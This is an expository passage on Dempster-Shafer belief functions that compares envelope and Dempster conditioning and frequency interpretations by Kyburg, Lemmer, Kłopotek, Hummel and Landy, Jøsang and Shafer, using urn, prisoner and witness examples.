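The envelope formula follows from counting balls. Let x be the share of balls in both A and B, and y the share in B but not in A. The conditional frequency is x / (x + y), which is lowest when x is as small and y as large as the labels allow. Those extremes are Bel(A ∩ B) and Pl(B ∩ not A), and both can occur in the same urn. Suppose every ball whose label overlaps B ∩ not A has its true label there, and every other ball whose label isn't inside A ∩ B has its true label outside B. The second assignment is possible because such a ball's label must include an answer outside B. The upper limit follows in the same way.

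The envelope formula requires Bel(B) > 0. Otherwise some urn that fits the labels has no balls in B, so its conditional frequency is undefined. Fagin and Halpern found essentially the same formula in several earlier works, including Dempster's 1967 paper.

The two methods agree when every label lies entirely inside B or entirely outside it, because we can then tell from the readings which balls belong to B. When B is red, the camera's labels {a, b} and {c} meet this condition, but the scale's label {b, c} does not because it covers both red and blue balls.

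Fagin and Halpern's main theorem is that envelope conditioning always produces another belief function. This isn't obvious, because the lower envelope of a set of distributions often isn't a belief function. For example, suppose a sensor labels 30 balls, 10 of them {a}, 10 {b, d} and 10 {c, d}. If we condition on the ball not being d, the envelope formula gives masses of 1/3 on {a}, 1/6 on {a, b}, 1/6 on {a, c} and 1/3 on {a, b, c}. These masses are nonnegative and sum to 1, so they define a belief function. But the sensor never labeled any ball {a, b}, so the masses are no longer the shares of balls with each label. The conditional beliefs are still lower limits on shares, but they no longer equal the exact share of balls whose labels imply an answer.

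### Five objects

Kłopotek and Matuszewski show what Dempster conditioning does to individual labels. Their example uses the same true values and labels as their table of 20 objects, but with one object per row. The last column shows the labels after conditioning on {d₁, d₂}:

| Object | True value | Label | Label after Dempster conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | d₁ | {d₁} | {d₁} |
| 2 | d₂ | {d₂, d₃} | {d₂} |
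| 3 | d₃ | {d₂, d₃} | {d₂} |
| 4 | d₃ | {d₃} | dropped |
| 5 | d₁ | {d₁} | {d₁} |

Two of the four remaining labels are {d₁}, so Dempster conditioning gives d₁ a belief and plausibility of 0.5. The true conditional frequency is 2/3, since objects 1, 2 and 5 have true values in {d₁, d₂} and two of them are d₁. The envelope limits are 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.4) = 0.5 and 0.4 / (0.4 + 0) = 1. (The printed version of the table also drops object 5, but its label overlaps {d₁, d₂}, so it has to stay.)

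The error comes from object 3. Its true value is d₃, so it doesn't belong in the conditioned population, but its label overlaps {d₁, d₂}, so Dempster conditioning keeps it and gives it the false label {d₂}. The proof that belief and plausibility bound the true shares requires accurate labels, and one conditioning step can make an accurate sensor's labels inaccurate. Kłopotek and Matuszewski contrast this with ordinary probability, where conditioning removes some objects and leaves correct values on the rest. Under Dempster conditioning, the meaning of a label depends on how the population was selected.

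### The three prisoners

Fagin and Halpern test both methods on a well-known puzzle. One of three prisoners, a, b and c, is chosen at random to be pardoned, and the other two will be executed. Prisoner a asks the jailer to name one of the other two who will be executed, and the jailer truthfully names b. Prisoner a concludes that his chance of a pardon has risen from 1/3 to 1/2, since only he and c are left.

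Imagine 300 repetitions in which each prisoner receives the pardon 100 times:

| Pardoned | Trials | Prisoner the jailer names |
|---|---|---|
| a | 100 | b or c |
| b | 100 | c |
| c | 100 | b |

The jailer names b in all 100 trials where c is pardoned, and in some unknown number of the trials where a is pardoned. If he chooses between b and c by tossing a coin, he names b in about 50 of those trials, so a is pardoned in about 50 of the 150 trials where the jailer names b. This frequency is 1/3, so a has learned nothing about his own chances. The frequency is 0/100 if the jailer never names b when he has a choice, and 100/200 if he always does. In general, if he names b in a fraction α of the trials where a is pardoned, the frequency is α / (1 + α).

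Envelope conditioning gives this whole range, from 0 to 1/2. Dempster conditioning gives exactly 1/2, because it drops the 100 trials where b is pardoned and counts the jailer as having named b in all the others. This removes the uncertainty about the jailer's habits, although nobody has learned anything about them. Pearl's *Rejoinder to Comments on "Reasoning With Belief Functions"* uses the loss of the interval to warn those who treat belief functions as a quick approximation to probability intervals.

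The value of 1/2 is still a frequency, but of a different process. Fagin and Halpern's two-step process picks a block and then a member of it. If the second step instead picks a member of B whenever the block contains one, Dempster conditioning gives the correct limits. In the prisoners example, this changed process has the jailer name b whenever he truthfully can. In the scale example, it corresponds to an urn with 30 a balls and 70 b balls, where every heavy ball is red. Fagin and Halpern call this way of updating "somewhat unnatural".

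### Narrower intervals

The philosopher Henry Kyburg (1987), in *Bayesian and Non-Bayesian Evidential Updating*, proved that the pattern in these examples is general. If we start from the distributions compatible with a belief function and condition each one on B, then

lowest P(A | B) ≤ Bel(A ‖ B) ≤ Pl(A ‖ B) ≤ highest P(A | B)

The interval from Dempster conditioning therefore always lies inside the envelope interval. The envelope limits are the tightest that hold for every population fitting the data, so a narrower interval must exclude the conditional frequency in some population that might be the real one.

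Kyburg uses an urn of iron balls to illustrate the problem. The masses in his table correspond to 100 balls, of which 20 are white and magnetic, 10 are black and magnetic, and 50 are not magnetic. Each of the other 20 is either white and magnetic or not magnetic. The share of magnetic balls that are white is between 20/30 and 40/50, or about 0.67 to 0.8. (Kyburg's text gives the lower limit as 0.5, which doesn't match his table.) Dempster conditioning counts all 20 uncertain balls as magnetic and gives exactly 0.8. Someone who trusts that figure will pay $0.75 for a ticket that returns $1 if a magnetic ball is white. If the true share is 20/30, the buyer loses about 8 cents per ticket on average.

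Kyburg doesn't recommend conditioning sets of distributions in every case, because the resulting bounds can be too wide to be useful. Suppose 70% of the soft berries in an area are good to eat, and so are 60% of the red ones. Without further information, the share of good berries among those that are both soft and red could be anything from 0 to 1. Dempster's rule gives 0.42 / 0.54, or about 0.78, which Kyburg finds intuitively appealing. But he shows that this figure follows from ordinary probability if half of all the berries are good, and softness and redness are independent among the good berries and among the bad ones. If 65% of all berries are good and the same independence holds, it falls to about 0.65. Dempster's rule narrows the range by adding assumptions about the berries that would have to be checked in the field.

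Kyburg counts a decision as admissible if at least one distribution in the updated set gives it the highest expected value. Dempster updating leaves fewer distributions than envelope conditioning, so it may leave only one admissible decision where envelope conditioning leaves several. Kyburg suggests that this extra narrowing may belong in a rule for making decisions, separate from the rule for weighing evidence.

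### A calculus without Dempster's rule

In *Quantifying knowledge with a new calculus for belief functions*, Timber Kerkvliet and Ronald Meester derive Dempster's conditioning formula without using his rule of combination. They interpret m(C) as the probability of knowing that the answer lies in C and nothing more. To condition on B, they keep the sets C that are consistent with B, intersect each with B, and rescale the probabilities to sum to 1.

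They multiply masses only for separate phenomena, such as two coins. They reject Dempster's rule because it multiplies masses that describe one phenomenon, as in the urn calculation that treated each pair of balls as one ball. They see no need for any rule that combines mass functions on the same frame.

To defend their conditioning, Kerkvliet and Meester give an example of a crime with strong evidence that one of two parents is guilty, but not which one, and weak evidence against their son. The masses are 0.9 on {father, mother} and 0.1 on {son}. If the culprit is known to be a man, Dempster conditioning gives the father a belief of 0.9, while the envelope range runs from 0 to 0.9. They find 0.9 more appropriate. As a frequency, however, 0.9 is the highest possible value. If the mother were guilty in all 90 of the parent cases out of 100, the father would be guilty in none of the cases with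 a male culprit.

Their theorem explains the difference. Dempster's conditional belief is the lowest P(A | B) among the compatible distributions that make B as probable as possible. In the example, learning that the culprit is a man discards every distribution in which the mother might be guilty. They accept that the compatible distributions therefore can't be a list that contains the true one, because conditioning might discard it. This rules out a frequency reading of their conditional beliefs. For unconditional beliefs, however, they prove that Bel(A) is the greatest lower limit their theory supports for the frequency of A in a long run of independent trials.

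In Kerkvliet and Meester's casino example, two croupiers each toss a fair coin and then, with probability 1/2, get a chance to change the result. The player doesn't know how they choose, and learns only that the two final results match. Dempster conditioning gives "both heads" a belief of 5/14 (about 0.36). But if both croupiers choose tails whenever they can, each shows heads on a quarter of the plays. In 1,600 plays, both show heads about 100 times and both show tails about 900 times, so only about 10% of the matching results are heads. Kerkvliet and Meester would use 0.36 for a single bet, but they allow that a player who has watched many rounds might do better with ordinary probabilities.

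Dempster conditioning gives correct frequencies when the observer learns that every ball in the urn is in B. Suppose the observer learns that the urn contains no c balls. Every ball labelled {b, c} must then be b, and the working scale's counts show that exactly 30% of the balls are a. Accurate labels cannot contradict a fact about every ball, so the method drops none of them. It can go wrong when some labels lie entirely outside B. The method drops those labels because their balls are outside B, but it shortens the other labels as if all the remaining balls were inside it.

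Meester and Kerkvliet's *A new look at conditional probability with belief functions* (2019) later built a similar distinction into a theory of repeated experiments. It calls conditioning "contingent" if the event might not have occurred, and "necessary" if it turns out that the event had to occur. The theory covers Fagin and Halpern's method and a version by Smets that leaves out the rescaling. The paper shows that Dempster's original definition has no direct interpretation in this theory.

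Didier Dubois and Henri Prade made a related distinction between revision and focusing, which Smets describes in *Jeffrey's rule of conditioning generalized to belief functions* (2013). Revision takes in new information, while focusing only changes the reference class, such as from all the balls to the red ones. Conditional frequencies involve focusing. Smets analyzes only revision, so his rules are not meant for conditional frequencies.

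### What could have been learned

Shafer doubts that choosing between the two formulas addresses the underlying problem. He holds that conditioning is strictly justified only under a protocol for new information, a set of rules that fixes in advance what one might learn and when. He points out that the three prisoners puzzle began as a puzzle about ordinary probability. If prisoner a conditions on "b will be executed", Bayes' rule also gives him a chance of 1/2. Prisoner a should instead condition on "the jailer names b", which requires knowing how the jailer chooses whom to name.

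Fagin and Halpern's envelope gives the right range because their version already includes the jailer's answer in the frame. Shafer doesn't defend the answer of 1/2 either. In his view, the jailer's choice of what to reveal is biased because he never names prisoner a, and this bias violates the independence that Dempster's rule needs.

The reporting protocol also matters for the urn. Suppose an informant reports one true fact about each ball drawn, its weight if it is an a and its colour otherwise. The observer then hears "red" only for b balls, so the share of a among balls reported as red is 0. The envelope limits of 0.3 and 1 are still correct for the share of a among all red balls, but the observer's ball comes from the group reported as red. Conditioning on "red" answers the observer's question only if the informant reports "red" for every red ball, or at least chooses which fact to report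 without regard to whether the ball is an a or a b.

In everyday reasoning there is usually no protocol. Shafer still accepts conditioning there as an analogy, provided that the choice of information isn't systematically biased. He admits that he can't state this condition more precisely without specifying a random mechanism, which would amount to a protocol. His requirement doesn't change the arithmetic of conditional frequencies, but anyone who applies that arithmetic to a particular ball must explain how the information arrived.

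He uses the same idea to answer an objection from Pearl, Fagin and Halpern. Suppose that 50 of 100 balls are light and 50 are heavy, and that each is red or blue but nobody knows which. Call a ball matched if it is light and red or heavy and blue. Every light ball could be blue and every heavy ball red, so the belief that a ball is matched is 0. Dempster conditioning on "red" raises this belief to 0.5, and so does conditioning on "blue". The objection is that an observer who will believe "matched" to degree 0.5 whichever colour turns up should already believe it to that degree.

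Shafer replies that this argument is persuasive only when a probability model says that the observer will learn one colour or the other. Conditioning a set of distributions can cause a similar oddity. The share of light balls is exactly 0.5 overall, but it could be anything from 0 to 1 among the red balls, and likewise among the blue. Read as frequencies, however, these wide ranges are correct for every urn that contains balls of both colours, while the conditional belief of 0.5 in "matched" is false for the urn where every light ball is blue and every heavy ball is red.

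### The order of learning

Envelope conditioning has its own weakness, because the result can depend on whether the observer learns the same information in one step or two. Suppose the observer learns that one of the 30 balls labelled {a}, {b, d} and {c, d} is not d, and conditions on that. The belief in a is then 1/3, and the plausibility of b is 1/6 + 1/3 = 1/2. If the observer then learns that the ball isn't c either, the belief in a becomes (1/3) / (1/3 + 1/2) = 0.4. If the observer instead learns at once that the ball is a or b, the belief in a is (1/3) / (1/3 + 1/3) = 0.5, and learning afterwards that it isn't d doesn't change this.

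The limit of 0.4 is correct but too loose. The original labels show that there are 10 a balls and at most 10 b balls, so b can't be more common than a. The belief function after the first step doesn't record this, so it allows a share of 1/2 for b and 1/3 for a. Each round of conditioning can lose information in this way, but the true share always stays within the limits. An observer can avoid the loss by keeping the original mass function and conditioning it once on everything learned so far.

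Dempster conditioning gives the same result in any order, here exactly 0.5 for a, although the true share could be anything from 0.5 to 1. Conditioning every distribution in a set also gives the same result in any order, as long as one keeps the whole set instead of reducing it to its limits at each step. *Updating Sets of Probabilities* (2009) includes this among its postulates for characterising conditioning. Shafer isn't convinced that order should be irrelevant, because under a protocol whatever one learns later is a subset of what one learned earlier, so nobody could have learned the same two things in reverse order.

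## Populations in which Dempster's rule gives exact frequencies

Dempster conditioning gave the wrong shares because it counted objects outside the conditioned population as members and shortened their labels to fit. If someone actually altered a population this way, the rule would give the correct shares for the altered population. Several authors have built such populations, for combination as well as conditioning.

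### Balls that get their true labels last

For any two mass functions m₁ and m₂ that don't completely contradict each other, Lemmer also shows how to build an urn of balls for which Dempster's rule gives the correct limiting frequencies. The balls start with no true labels. One sensor labels them at random, so that the share of balls with each label equals its mass in m₁. Another sensor independently does the same with m₂. Someone then compares the two labels on each ball, discards the ball if the labels have no answer in common, and otherwise chooses its true label from the answers that both labels allow.

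With 1,000 balls and the masses of the working scale and the camera, the result is:

| Label from m₁ | Label from m₂ | Balls | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a} | {a, b} | 180 | true label a |
| {a} | {c} | 120 | thrown away |
| {b, c} | {a, b} | 420 | true label b |
| {b, c} | {c} | 280 | true label c |

Among the 880 remaining balls, the shares are 0.205, 0.477 and 0.318. Dempster's rule gives these same figures, which were wrong for the urn with 30 a, 30 b and 40 c balls. Throwing away 120 of the 1,000 balls has the same effect as dividing by 0.88.

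With the jammed scale's masses, 80 balls have contradictory labels and 920 remain. Of these, 180 have labels that leave both a and b open, so the person who picks the true labels can choose either. Choosing b for all 180 makes the share of a 120/920, or 0.130, and choosing a for all of them makes it 300/920, or 0.326. These are the rule's belief and plausibility for a. As with a single sensor, a and b can't both have their lowest shares in the same urn.

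*The Assumptions Behind Dempster's Rule* (2013) describes the same procedure as a probability distribution. Each source can be in various states, and each state points to a set of answers. Dempster's rule amounts to one particular joint distribution over the sources' states, so justifying the rule means justifying that distribution. Lemmer built his urn to have this distribution. For an existing urn, someone has to show that its labels are distributed this way.

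The match fails when Dempster's rule is applied again to masses counted from the finished urn. Both labels on every remaining ball contain its true label, so both sensors are now accurate. But only 180 of the 880 balls have the label {a} from the first sensor, a share of 0.205 instead of the original 0.3, and the share with the label {c} from the second sensor has fallen from 0.4 to 0.318. Combining these new masses gives a belief in a of 0.149, although its true share is 0.205. The original masses describe the labels before any balls were thrown away, so they remain correct only when the conflict is 0 and all the balls stay.

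### Kłopotek's labelled populations

Lemmer's balls have no properties for the sensors to detect. In Kłopotek's version the objects already exist, and people examine them with possibly unreliable tests. For each object and each set of answers A, a test returns yes or no. Yes means that at least one answer in A fits the object as far as the test can tell, and testers answer yes when in doubt. The test for the whole frame always returns yes. If the test for a set returns yes, so do the tests for every set containing it and for at least one single answer within it.

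An object can therefore pass the tests for two answers that exclude each other. Kłopotek accepts this because the true answer may be impossible or impractical to find. Striking a match is the best test of whether it lights, but it uses up the match, so people check its colour and dryness instead.

The three functions are then shares of objects with particular test results:

m(A) = the share that pass the single-answer test for every member of A and for no other answer

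Bel(A) = the share that fail the test for the answers outside A

Pl(A) = the share that pass the test for A

Kłopotek stresses that Bel and Pl are exact probabilities in this interpretation, not bounds on a probability. He counts only test results, so both values are correct even if the tests are often wrong.

His example is a shopper who can't afford a laboratory test for shampoo. The shopper takes heavy television advertising as a sign of high quality, and an attractive bottle without advertising as a sign of moderate quality. Shampoo with poor packaging or a missing or past date is classed as suspicious if it smells acceptable and dangerous if it smells awful. A heavily advertised shampoo with an awful smell and a past date therefore passes the tests for both high quality and danger. The shopper also classifies shops as good or bad by their floors, furniture and staff, and some shops pass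 both tests.

The table shows the results for 723 bottles. Where a number changes, the figure after the arrow is the count after the shopper imposes a belief that good shops sell no suspicious or dangerous shampoo:

| Quality tests passed | Bad shop | Good shop | Both shop tests passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | 20 | 100 → 112 | 70 | 190 → 202 |
| moderate | 80 | 100 → 127 | 110 | 290 → 317 |
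| suspicious | 50 → 65 | 5 → 0 | 15 → 0 | 70 → 65 |
| dangerous | 10 → 13 | 1 → 0 | 3 → 0 | 14 → 13 |
| high and suspicious | 15 | 10 → 0 | 14 | 39 → 29 |
| moderate and suspicious | 30 | 20 → 0 | 25 | 75 → 55 |
| high and dangerous | 8 | 2 → 0 | 3 | 13 → 11 |
| moderate and dangerous | 15 | 7 → 0 | 10 | 32 → 25 |
| total | 228 → 246 | 245 → 239 | 250 → 232 | 723 → 717 |

Before the change, the belief in high quality is 190/723, or about 0.26, because 190 bottles pass only the test for high quality. The plausibility is (190 + 39 + 13)/723, or about 0.33. The other 481 bottles fail that test, although the paper prints 581. The paper also gives 343 as the number of bottles that pass the test for "suspicious or dangerous", where the table gives 243.

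To impose the belief, the shopper gives every bottle the same label, L, which contains every combination of quality and shop except "suspicious, good shop" and "dangerous, good shop". Relabelling then takes two steps:

1. If a bottle passes no test for a combination in L, the shopper drops it from the records. This removes 6 bottles, 5 suspicious and 1 dangerous, all from good shops.
2. If a bottle passes at least one, the shopper keeps it but deletes any results outside L.

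The deletions affect 109 bottles. Eighteen suspicious or dangerous bottles from shops that passed both tests are now recorded as coming from bad shops. Another 39 bottles from good shops lose a "suspicious" or "dangerous" result and keep only "high" or "moderate". Kłopotek remarks that the bad smell "was just concealed". The other 52 bottles lose one of four possible combinations but stay in the same cell of the table.

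Dempster's rule gives the same result. Combining the original masses with a mass of 1 on L produces a conflict of 6/723, and the mass on "high, good shop" becomes (100 + 10 + 2)/717 = 112/717. All the new masses in the paper are correct and add up to 1, but four of the beliefs printed beside them are too low. For example, the paper gives one set a belief of 184/717, but the masses of its subsets add up to 296/717.

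Kłopotek proves that this kind of relabelling always agrees with Dempster's rule. The result is again a labelled population, so a user can relabel it repeatedly and check the belief function against the records each time. After relabelling, belief can no longer be read as a lower limit on true shares.

### Random relabelling

To cover combination in general, Kłopotek draws each object's label at random from a list, with probabilities m₂ and regardless of the object, then drops or shortens as before. In the shampoo example, one expert runs the full tests on 30% of the bottles, and another, who shares the shopper's belief, handles the other 70%. On average, this drops 4.2 of the 6 forbidden bottles and leaves 718.8 bottles.

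Kłopotek's theorem states that the average belief function after random relabelling equals the combination by Dempster's rule. The equality is exact for average counts but only approximate for average shares. Take an urn with one a ball and one b ball, and label each ball either {a} or the whole frame with equal probability. The a ball always stays, and the b ball stays only if its label is the whole frame. The average counts are 1 and 0.5, and these counts give 2/3 for a's share, as in Dempster's rule. But a's share is 1 when the b ball is removed and 1/2 when it stays, so its average is 3/4. The difference shrinks as the population grows.

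The procedure also reproduces the rule's figures for the scale and the camera, but the camera can't take part. Suppose 1,000 balls have the true shares of Lemmer's urn. The scale tests them, and every heavy ball passes for both b and c. Someone then gives each ball the label {a, b} with probability 0.6 or {c} with probability 0.4, without looking at its colour. The average result is:

| True label | Balls at the start | Dropped | Final label {a} | Final label {b} | Final label {c} |
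|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 300 | 120 | 180 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 300 | 0 | 0 | 180 | 120 |
| c | 400 | 0 | 0 | 240 | 160 |
| total | 1,000 | 120 | 180 | 420 | 280 |

The bottom row matches Lemmer's constructed urn. Every dropped ball is an a. Of the 880 remaining balls, 420 have the final label b, and this frequency is exactly the rule's belief in b, 0.477. But the label is wrong for 240 of those 420 balls, and 360 of the 880 have the wrong final label. Only 300 of the 880 are really b, a share of 0.341.

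Kłopotek compares random relabelling to a clinic that assigns patients to doctors more or less at random. Each doctor considers only some diseases and, when a patient's illness isn't among them, may declare the patient healthy or diagnose a related illness. The clinic's statistics therefore depend on the assignments and on which diseases each doctor considers, as well as on the patients' illnesses. Kłopotek adds that the statistics usually come close to the true figures, but his theorems don't guarantee this.

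### A theory of prejudices?

Kłopotek concludes that Dempster-Shafer theory is misnamed and calls it "a theory of prejudices rather than a theory of evidence". He argues that two experts' opinions can be independent of each other but not of the subject, because someone whose opinion ignores the subject is not an expert. In his interpretation, however, the labels are independent of the objects, and any object that doesn't fit its label is discarded.

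This describes random relabelling well, but it isn't a property of Dempster's rule itself. If every object's true answer is in L, and the tests never rule out a true answer, relabelling removes no objects and deletes only false possibilities. This happens, for example, when we learn that an urn contains no c balls. In the urn with 25 balls of each combination of weight and colour, a real camera gives the same figures as the rule without any relabelling. Replacing the camera with a random colour label would give about half of the balls the wrong colour, although the four shares would still be right on average.

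Kłopotek also claims to have refuted Smets's view that the theory can have no frequency interpretation. Smets developed his own version of the theory to justify modeling a person's beliefs with belief functions and Dempster's rule. He complained that authors who start from probabilities usually explain how beliefs arise but not how they change. Kłopotek's theorems cover both, giving the belief function and its update a meaning in terms of counts, and so refute the claim that no such interpretation can exist.

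Kłopotek also claims to have found "the true interpretation", but that doesn't follow, because other populations reproduce the rule too. Nor does his interpretation show that Smets's users mean what Kłopotek's numbers measure. Someone who combines two witnesses' reports wants to know what happened, and a label drawn without regard to the event can't help with that.

### Committees of two

Hummel and Landy (1986), in *Evidence as Opinions of Experts*, count experts instead of objects. Each source is a group of experts considering the same question, and each expert lists the answers he or she thinks possible. The mass m(A) is the share of experts whose list is exactly A, and some experts can have more weight than others.

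To combine two groups, Hummel and Landy form every possible committee of one expert from each group. A committee considers an answer possible only if both of its members do. For the scale and the camera, suppose 3 of 10 experts in one group list {a} and 7 list {b, c}, while in the other group 6 list {a, b} and 4 list {c}. Of the 100 committees, 18 settle on a, 42 on b and 28 on c. In each of the other 12, the two members have no answer in common, so Hummel and Landy record the committee as having no opinion. Among the 88 committees with an opinion, the shares for a, b and c are again 0.205, 0.477 and 0.318.

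Each of these numbers is an exact share of committees, and none of them depends on the ball's true label. If the experts are discussing a ball that is really an a, 70 of the 88 committees are wrong.

Hummel and Landy describe a Bayesian process in which each expert can hold a probability for every answer, and a committee multiplies its members' probabilities, divides by the prior probability and rescales. Dempster's rule tracks only which answers have a probability above 0. Hummel and Landy accept that this loses information, since the theory treats a likely answer and a remotely possible one alike. If one expert thinks a is almost certain and b barely possible, and another thinks c is almost certain and b barely possible, their committee is certain of b.

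Hummel and Landy admit two further limitations. Their committees combine opinions as if the sources were independent, and they suggest that it might be more reasonable for a single group of experts to update its opinions as information arrives. The committees also make a majority look stronger than it is. If 7 of 10 experts choose a and 3 choose b, and a second group divides the same way, pooling all 20 experts would leave the share of a at 0.7. Of the 100 possible committees, 49 settle on a, 9 on b and 42 on nothing, so the share of a among those that settle on an answer is 49/58, or about 0.84. Hummel and Landy note that pooling might seem preferable, but it would break the connection with Dempster's rule.

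They also show that one can combine any number of groups without rescaling and then rescale once at the end. Kłopotek rejects versions of the theory that never rescale, because two experts who each assign belief 0.7 to an answer would have a combined belief of only about 0.5. He says that rescaling keeps the combined belief at 0.7, but rescaling actually raises it to 0.84. Both 0.49 and 0.84 are correct shares of committees, the first among all 100 and the second among the 58 that reach an opinion.

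### Constraints and random sets

The rule needs no false labels or imaginary committees when the two sources decide the outcome. Jøsang and Pope (2012), in *Dempster's Rule as Seen by Little Colored Balls*, used coloured balls to interpret the rule as a series of random constraints. Jøsang, Costa and Blasch (2013), in *Determining Model Correctness for Situations of Belief Fusion*, take the same view and consider it unsuited to combining evidence. In their example, two people are choosing a film and stay at home if there is none that both would watch.

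Lemmer's masses can describe two friends choosing among films a, b and c. One accepts only a on 30% of evenings and only b or c on the other 70%. The other accepts a or b on 60% of evenings and only c on 40%. If their moods are independent, no film suits both on 12 of 100 evenings, and they stay at home. On the other 88 they see a 18 times, b 42 times and c 28 times. Dempster's rule gives each film's exact share of those 88 evenings. No film was the correct answer before the friends decided, just as Lemmer's constructed balls had no true labels until someone assigned them.

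*Multi-Agent Preference Combination using Subjective Logic* (Jøsang, 2011) uses an extension of Dempster's rule to merge preferences, with mass on the whole frame standing for indifference. Jøsang warns against confusing this task with finding the most likely fact. For repeated observations of the same quantity, he recommends adding up the evidence instead. His paper *The Cumulative Rule for Belief Fusion* derives a rule for doing so from classical statistics. Given two complete and correct counts of the 100-ball urn, this rule returns 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, whereas Dempster's rule exaggerates the share of c.

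Each of these populations contains random sets, which are the results of random draws whose outcomes are sets, such as the label on a randomly chosen ball or the list held by a randomly chosen expert. Dempster's multivalued mapping already had this form, and his rule intersects two independent random sets, leaving out the draws where the intersection is empty. The random-set view is now standard. Denœux (2025), in *Generalised Evidence Theory*, presents Dempster-Shafer theory as the theory of random sets, and Zhou and Cuzzolin (2017) use this view to extend the law of total probability to belief functions.

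Kłopotek objects that two independent random sets become dependent once one excludes the empty intersections. He accepts the random-set view if each combination moves to a new population, as his relabelling does. Otherwise, Dempster's rule can give nonsensical results for real objects. In an example adapted from his, 50 of 100 objects violate "if P, then Q", and 50 have property P. Every violator has P and lacks Q, so the 50 objects with P are the violators and no object has both P and Q. Dempster's rule nevertheless gives "P and Q" a belief of 1/3.

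His attack on one of Smets's examples is less successful. In that example, a hostile stranger secretly picks one of three killers. Each killer has a random device that selects a gun with probability 0.2 and a knife otherwise. All three devices select a gun with probability 0.2³ = 0.008, which is the belief that the murderer will use a gun. It is also how often a bet on the gun is certain to win, whichever killer the stranger picks.

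Kłopotek adds three physicians and a second hostile stranger, who picks one of the physicians. Each physician lets the victim die with probability 0.8 after a shooting, and always after a stabbing. Kłopotek calculates a combined belief of about 0.0079 that the victim dies of a gunshot, but notes that the strangers could reduce that chance to 0.008 × 0.512, or about 0.0041. He concludes that Smets's interpretation is wrong.

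The higher figure comes from a mistake in the masses. With probability 0.48 the physicians' devices disagree, so after a shooting the victim could live or die. Kłopotek puts this mass on a set that leaves out "gun, victim saved". With that outcome included, Dempster's rule gives 0.0041. In a million murders, the three killers' devices would all select guns about 8,000 times, and in about 4,096 of those cases every physician would let the victim die. The rule counts these cases correctly because the conflict is 0 and the random devices are independent.

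### What the altered populations leave out

*Quantifying knowledge with a new calculus for belief functions* argues against the rule's independence assumption in general, on the grounds that all evidence about one phenomenon depends on the true outcome and so cannot be independent. This is too strong. In the urn with 25 balls of each combination of weight and colour, both properties depend on the kind of ball but are independent of each other. Still, the objection explains why so many of these constructions remove the connection between the labels and the truth. Lemmer's balls have no true label when the sensors act, Kłopotek's random labels do not depend on the object, and Hummel and Landy pair experts without considering who is right.

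How much this matters depends on what the user wants to count. A cinema that wants to know how often the two friends will buy tickets for film b can use 0.477 if it counts only the evenings when they go out. Over all evenings the share is 0.42. The problem is bigger for someone who buys tickets on the balls. In Kłopotek's relabelled urn, a ticket that pays $10 if a ball's final label is {b} is worth $4.77 on average. If the ticket pays only when the ball really is a b, it is worth $3.41 in the relabelled urn and $3 in the original one.

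In the paper on learning belief structures from data, Kłopotek explains why a frequency interpretation matters. People rarely build an advisory program for a single consultation, so its users eventually learn how often its advice was correct. Relabelled records can't show this, because they match the rule whether or not the labels are true. Finding that only 300 of the 880 balls are b requires examining the balls.

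## The view that belief functions need no frequency of truth

Many answers can't be checked the way an answer about an urn can, by examining the balls. In Shafer's example, a witness named Betty reports that a tree fell on his car. In his experience, witnesses like her are reliable 90% of the time, so he believes her to degree 0.9. That frequency comes from witnesses' reports about other things. There is no set of occasions on 90% of which a tree fell on his car, and Shafer doesn't think his belief needs one.

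If Shafer is right, Lemmer's test is too strict for most belief functions, because questions like the one about the tree have no true frequency for a belief function to bound.

### Questions without a population

A bound on a frequency needs a reference class, a group of cases in which the event can be counted. For a ball drawn from an urn, the class is the draws from that urn. For a burglary at one house in Los Angeles on one sunny afternoon, it could be every house in the city, the houses on that street or the houses that are empty at that hour, and each class has its own burglary rate. Shafer argues that sometimes no class is the right one, and that the different classes provide competing arguments for a person to weigh.

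The frequencies that people do know often describe their evidence, such as how often a certain kind of witness told the truth or how often a well-kept ledger turned out to be accurate. A belief function can use these frequencies without needing a rate at which trees fall on cars. Shafer writes, "There is no P(A)," and so refuses to call the belief in a fallen tree a lower limit on its probability.

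The demand for frequencies would also rule out much of ordinary probability. Within a probability model, only the outcomes of repeatable experiments and long-run averages have probabilities that are frequencies. A model of a century of weather, for example, also assigns a probability to the entire record, which happens only once.

Shafer concludes that people construct probabilities by comparing their evidence to a game of chance, where known long-run frequencies determine both fair bets and reasonable beliefs. For belief functions, he proposes games in which chance determines what the evidence means, which he calls canonical examples.

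### The witness of uncertain reliability

Suppose Betty comes from a class of witnesses of whom 80% are reliable, and Sally, the other witness, from a class of whom 60% are. A reliable witness's report is true, while an unreliable witness's report may be true or false and so is no evidence either way. Betty's report that the tree fell therefore puts mass 0.8 on "the tree fell" and 0.2 on the whole frame, {fell, did not fall}.

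If someone draws 100 pairs of witnesses from the two classes, independently, the expected numbers are:

| Betty | Sally | Pairs | Both report a fallen tree | Betty reports it, Sally denies it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reliable | reliable | 48 | it fell | impossible |
| reliable | unreliable | 32 | it fell | it fell |
| unreliable | reliable | 12 | it fell | it did not fall |
| unreliable | unreliable | 8 | unknown | unknown |

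If the witnesses agree, the tree must have fallen in every case except the last, so the belief that it fell is 0.48 + 0.32 + 0.12 = 0.92. If they contradict each other, they can't both be reliable. Dropping those 48 pairs leaves 52, and the belief that the tree fell is 32/52, or about 0.62. The belief that it didn't fall is 12/52, or about 0.23, and 8/52, or about 0.15, stays uncommitted. Dempster's rule gives the same results. All of these numbers are proportions of pairs of witnesses, not of trees.

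Whether these are also the right frequencies among pairs who actually agree or disagree depends on what unreliable witnesses do. If each unreliable witness tosses a coin to decide what to report, half the pairs in each of the last three groups contradict each other. That leaves 16, 6 and 4 pairs, so the shares are again 0.62, 0.23 and 0.15. If unreliable witnesses always deny the truth, the 48 reliable pairs agree, and so do the 8 unreliable pairs, because both members give the same false report. Of those 56 pairs, 48 are right, or 86%, which is below the belief of 0.92. Shafer excludes such cases by requiring that nothing systematically biases the way the two reports interact.

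Converting 0.92 into a probability that the tree fell requires a likelihood ratio for each report and a prior probability. Pearl translates a report that supports a proposition to degree p into a likelihood ratio of 1/(1 − p), meaning the report is that many times as probable if the proposition is true as if it is false. Betty's report has a ratio of 5 and Sally's has 2.5, so together they multiply the odds by 12.5. If a tree falls on one parked car in 1,000, the odds go from 1:999 to 12.5:999, a probability of about 1.2%.

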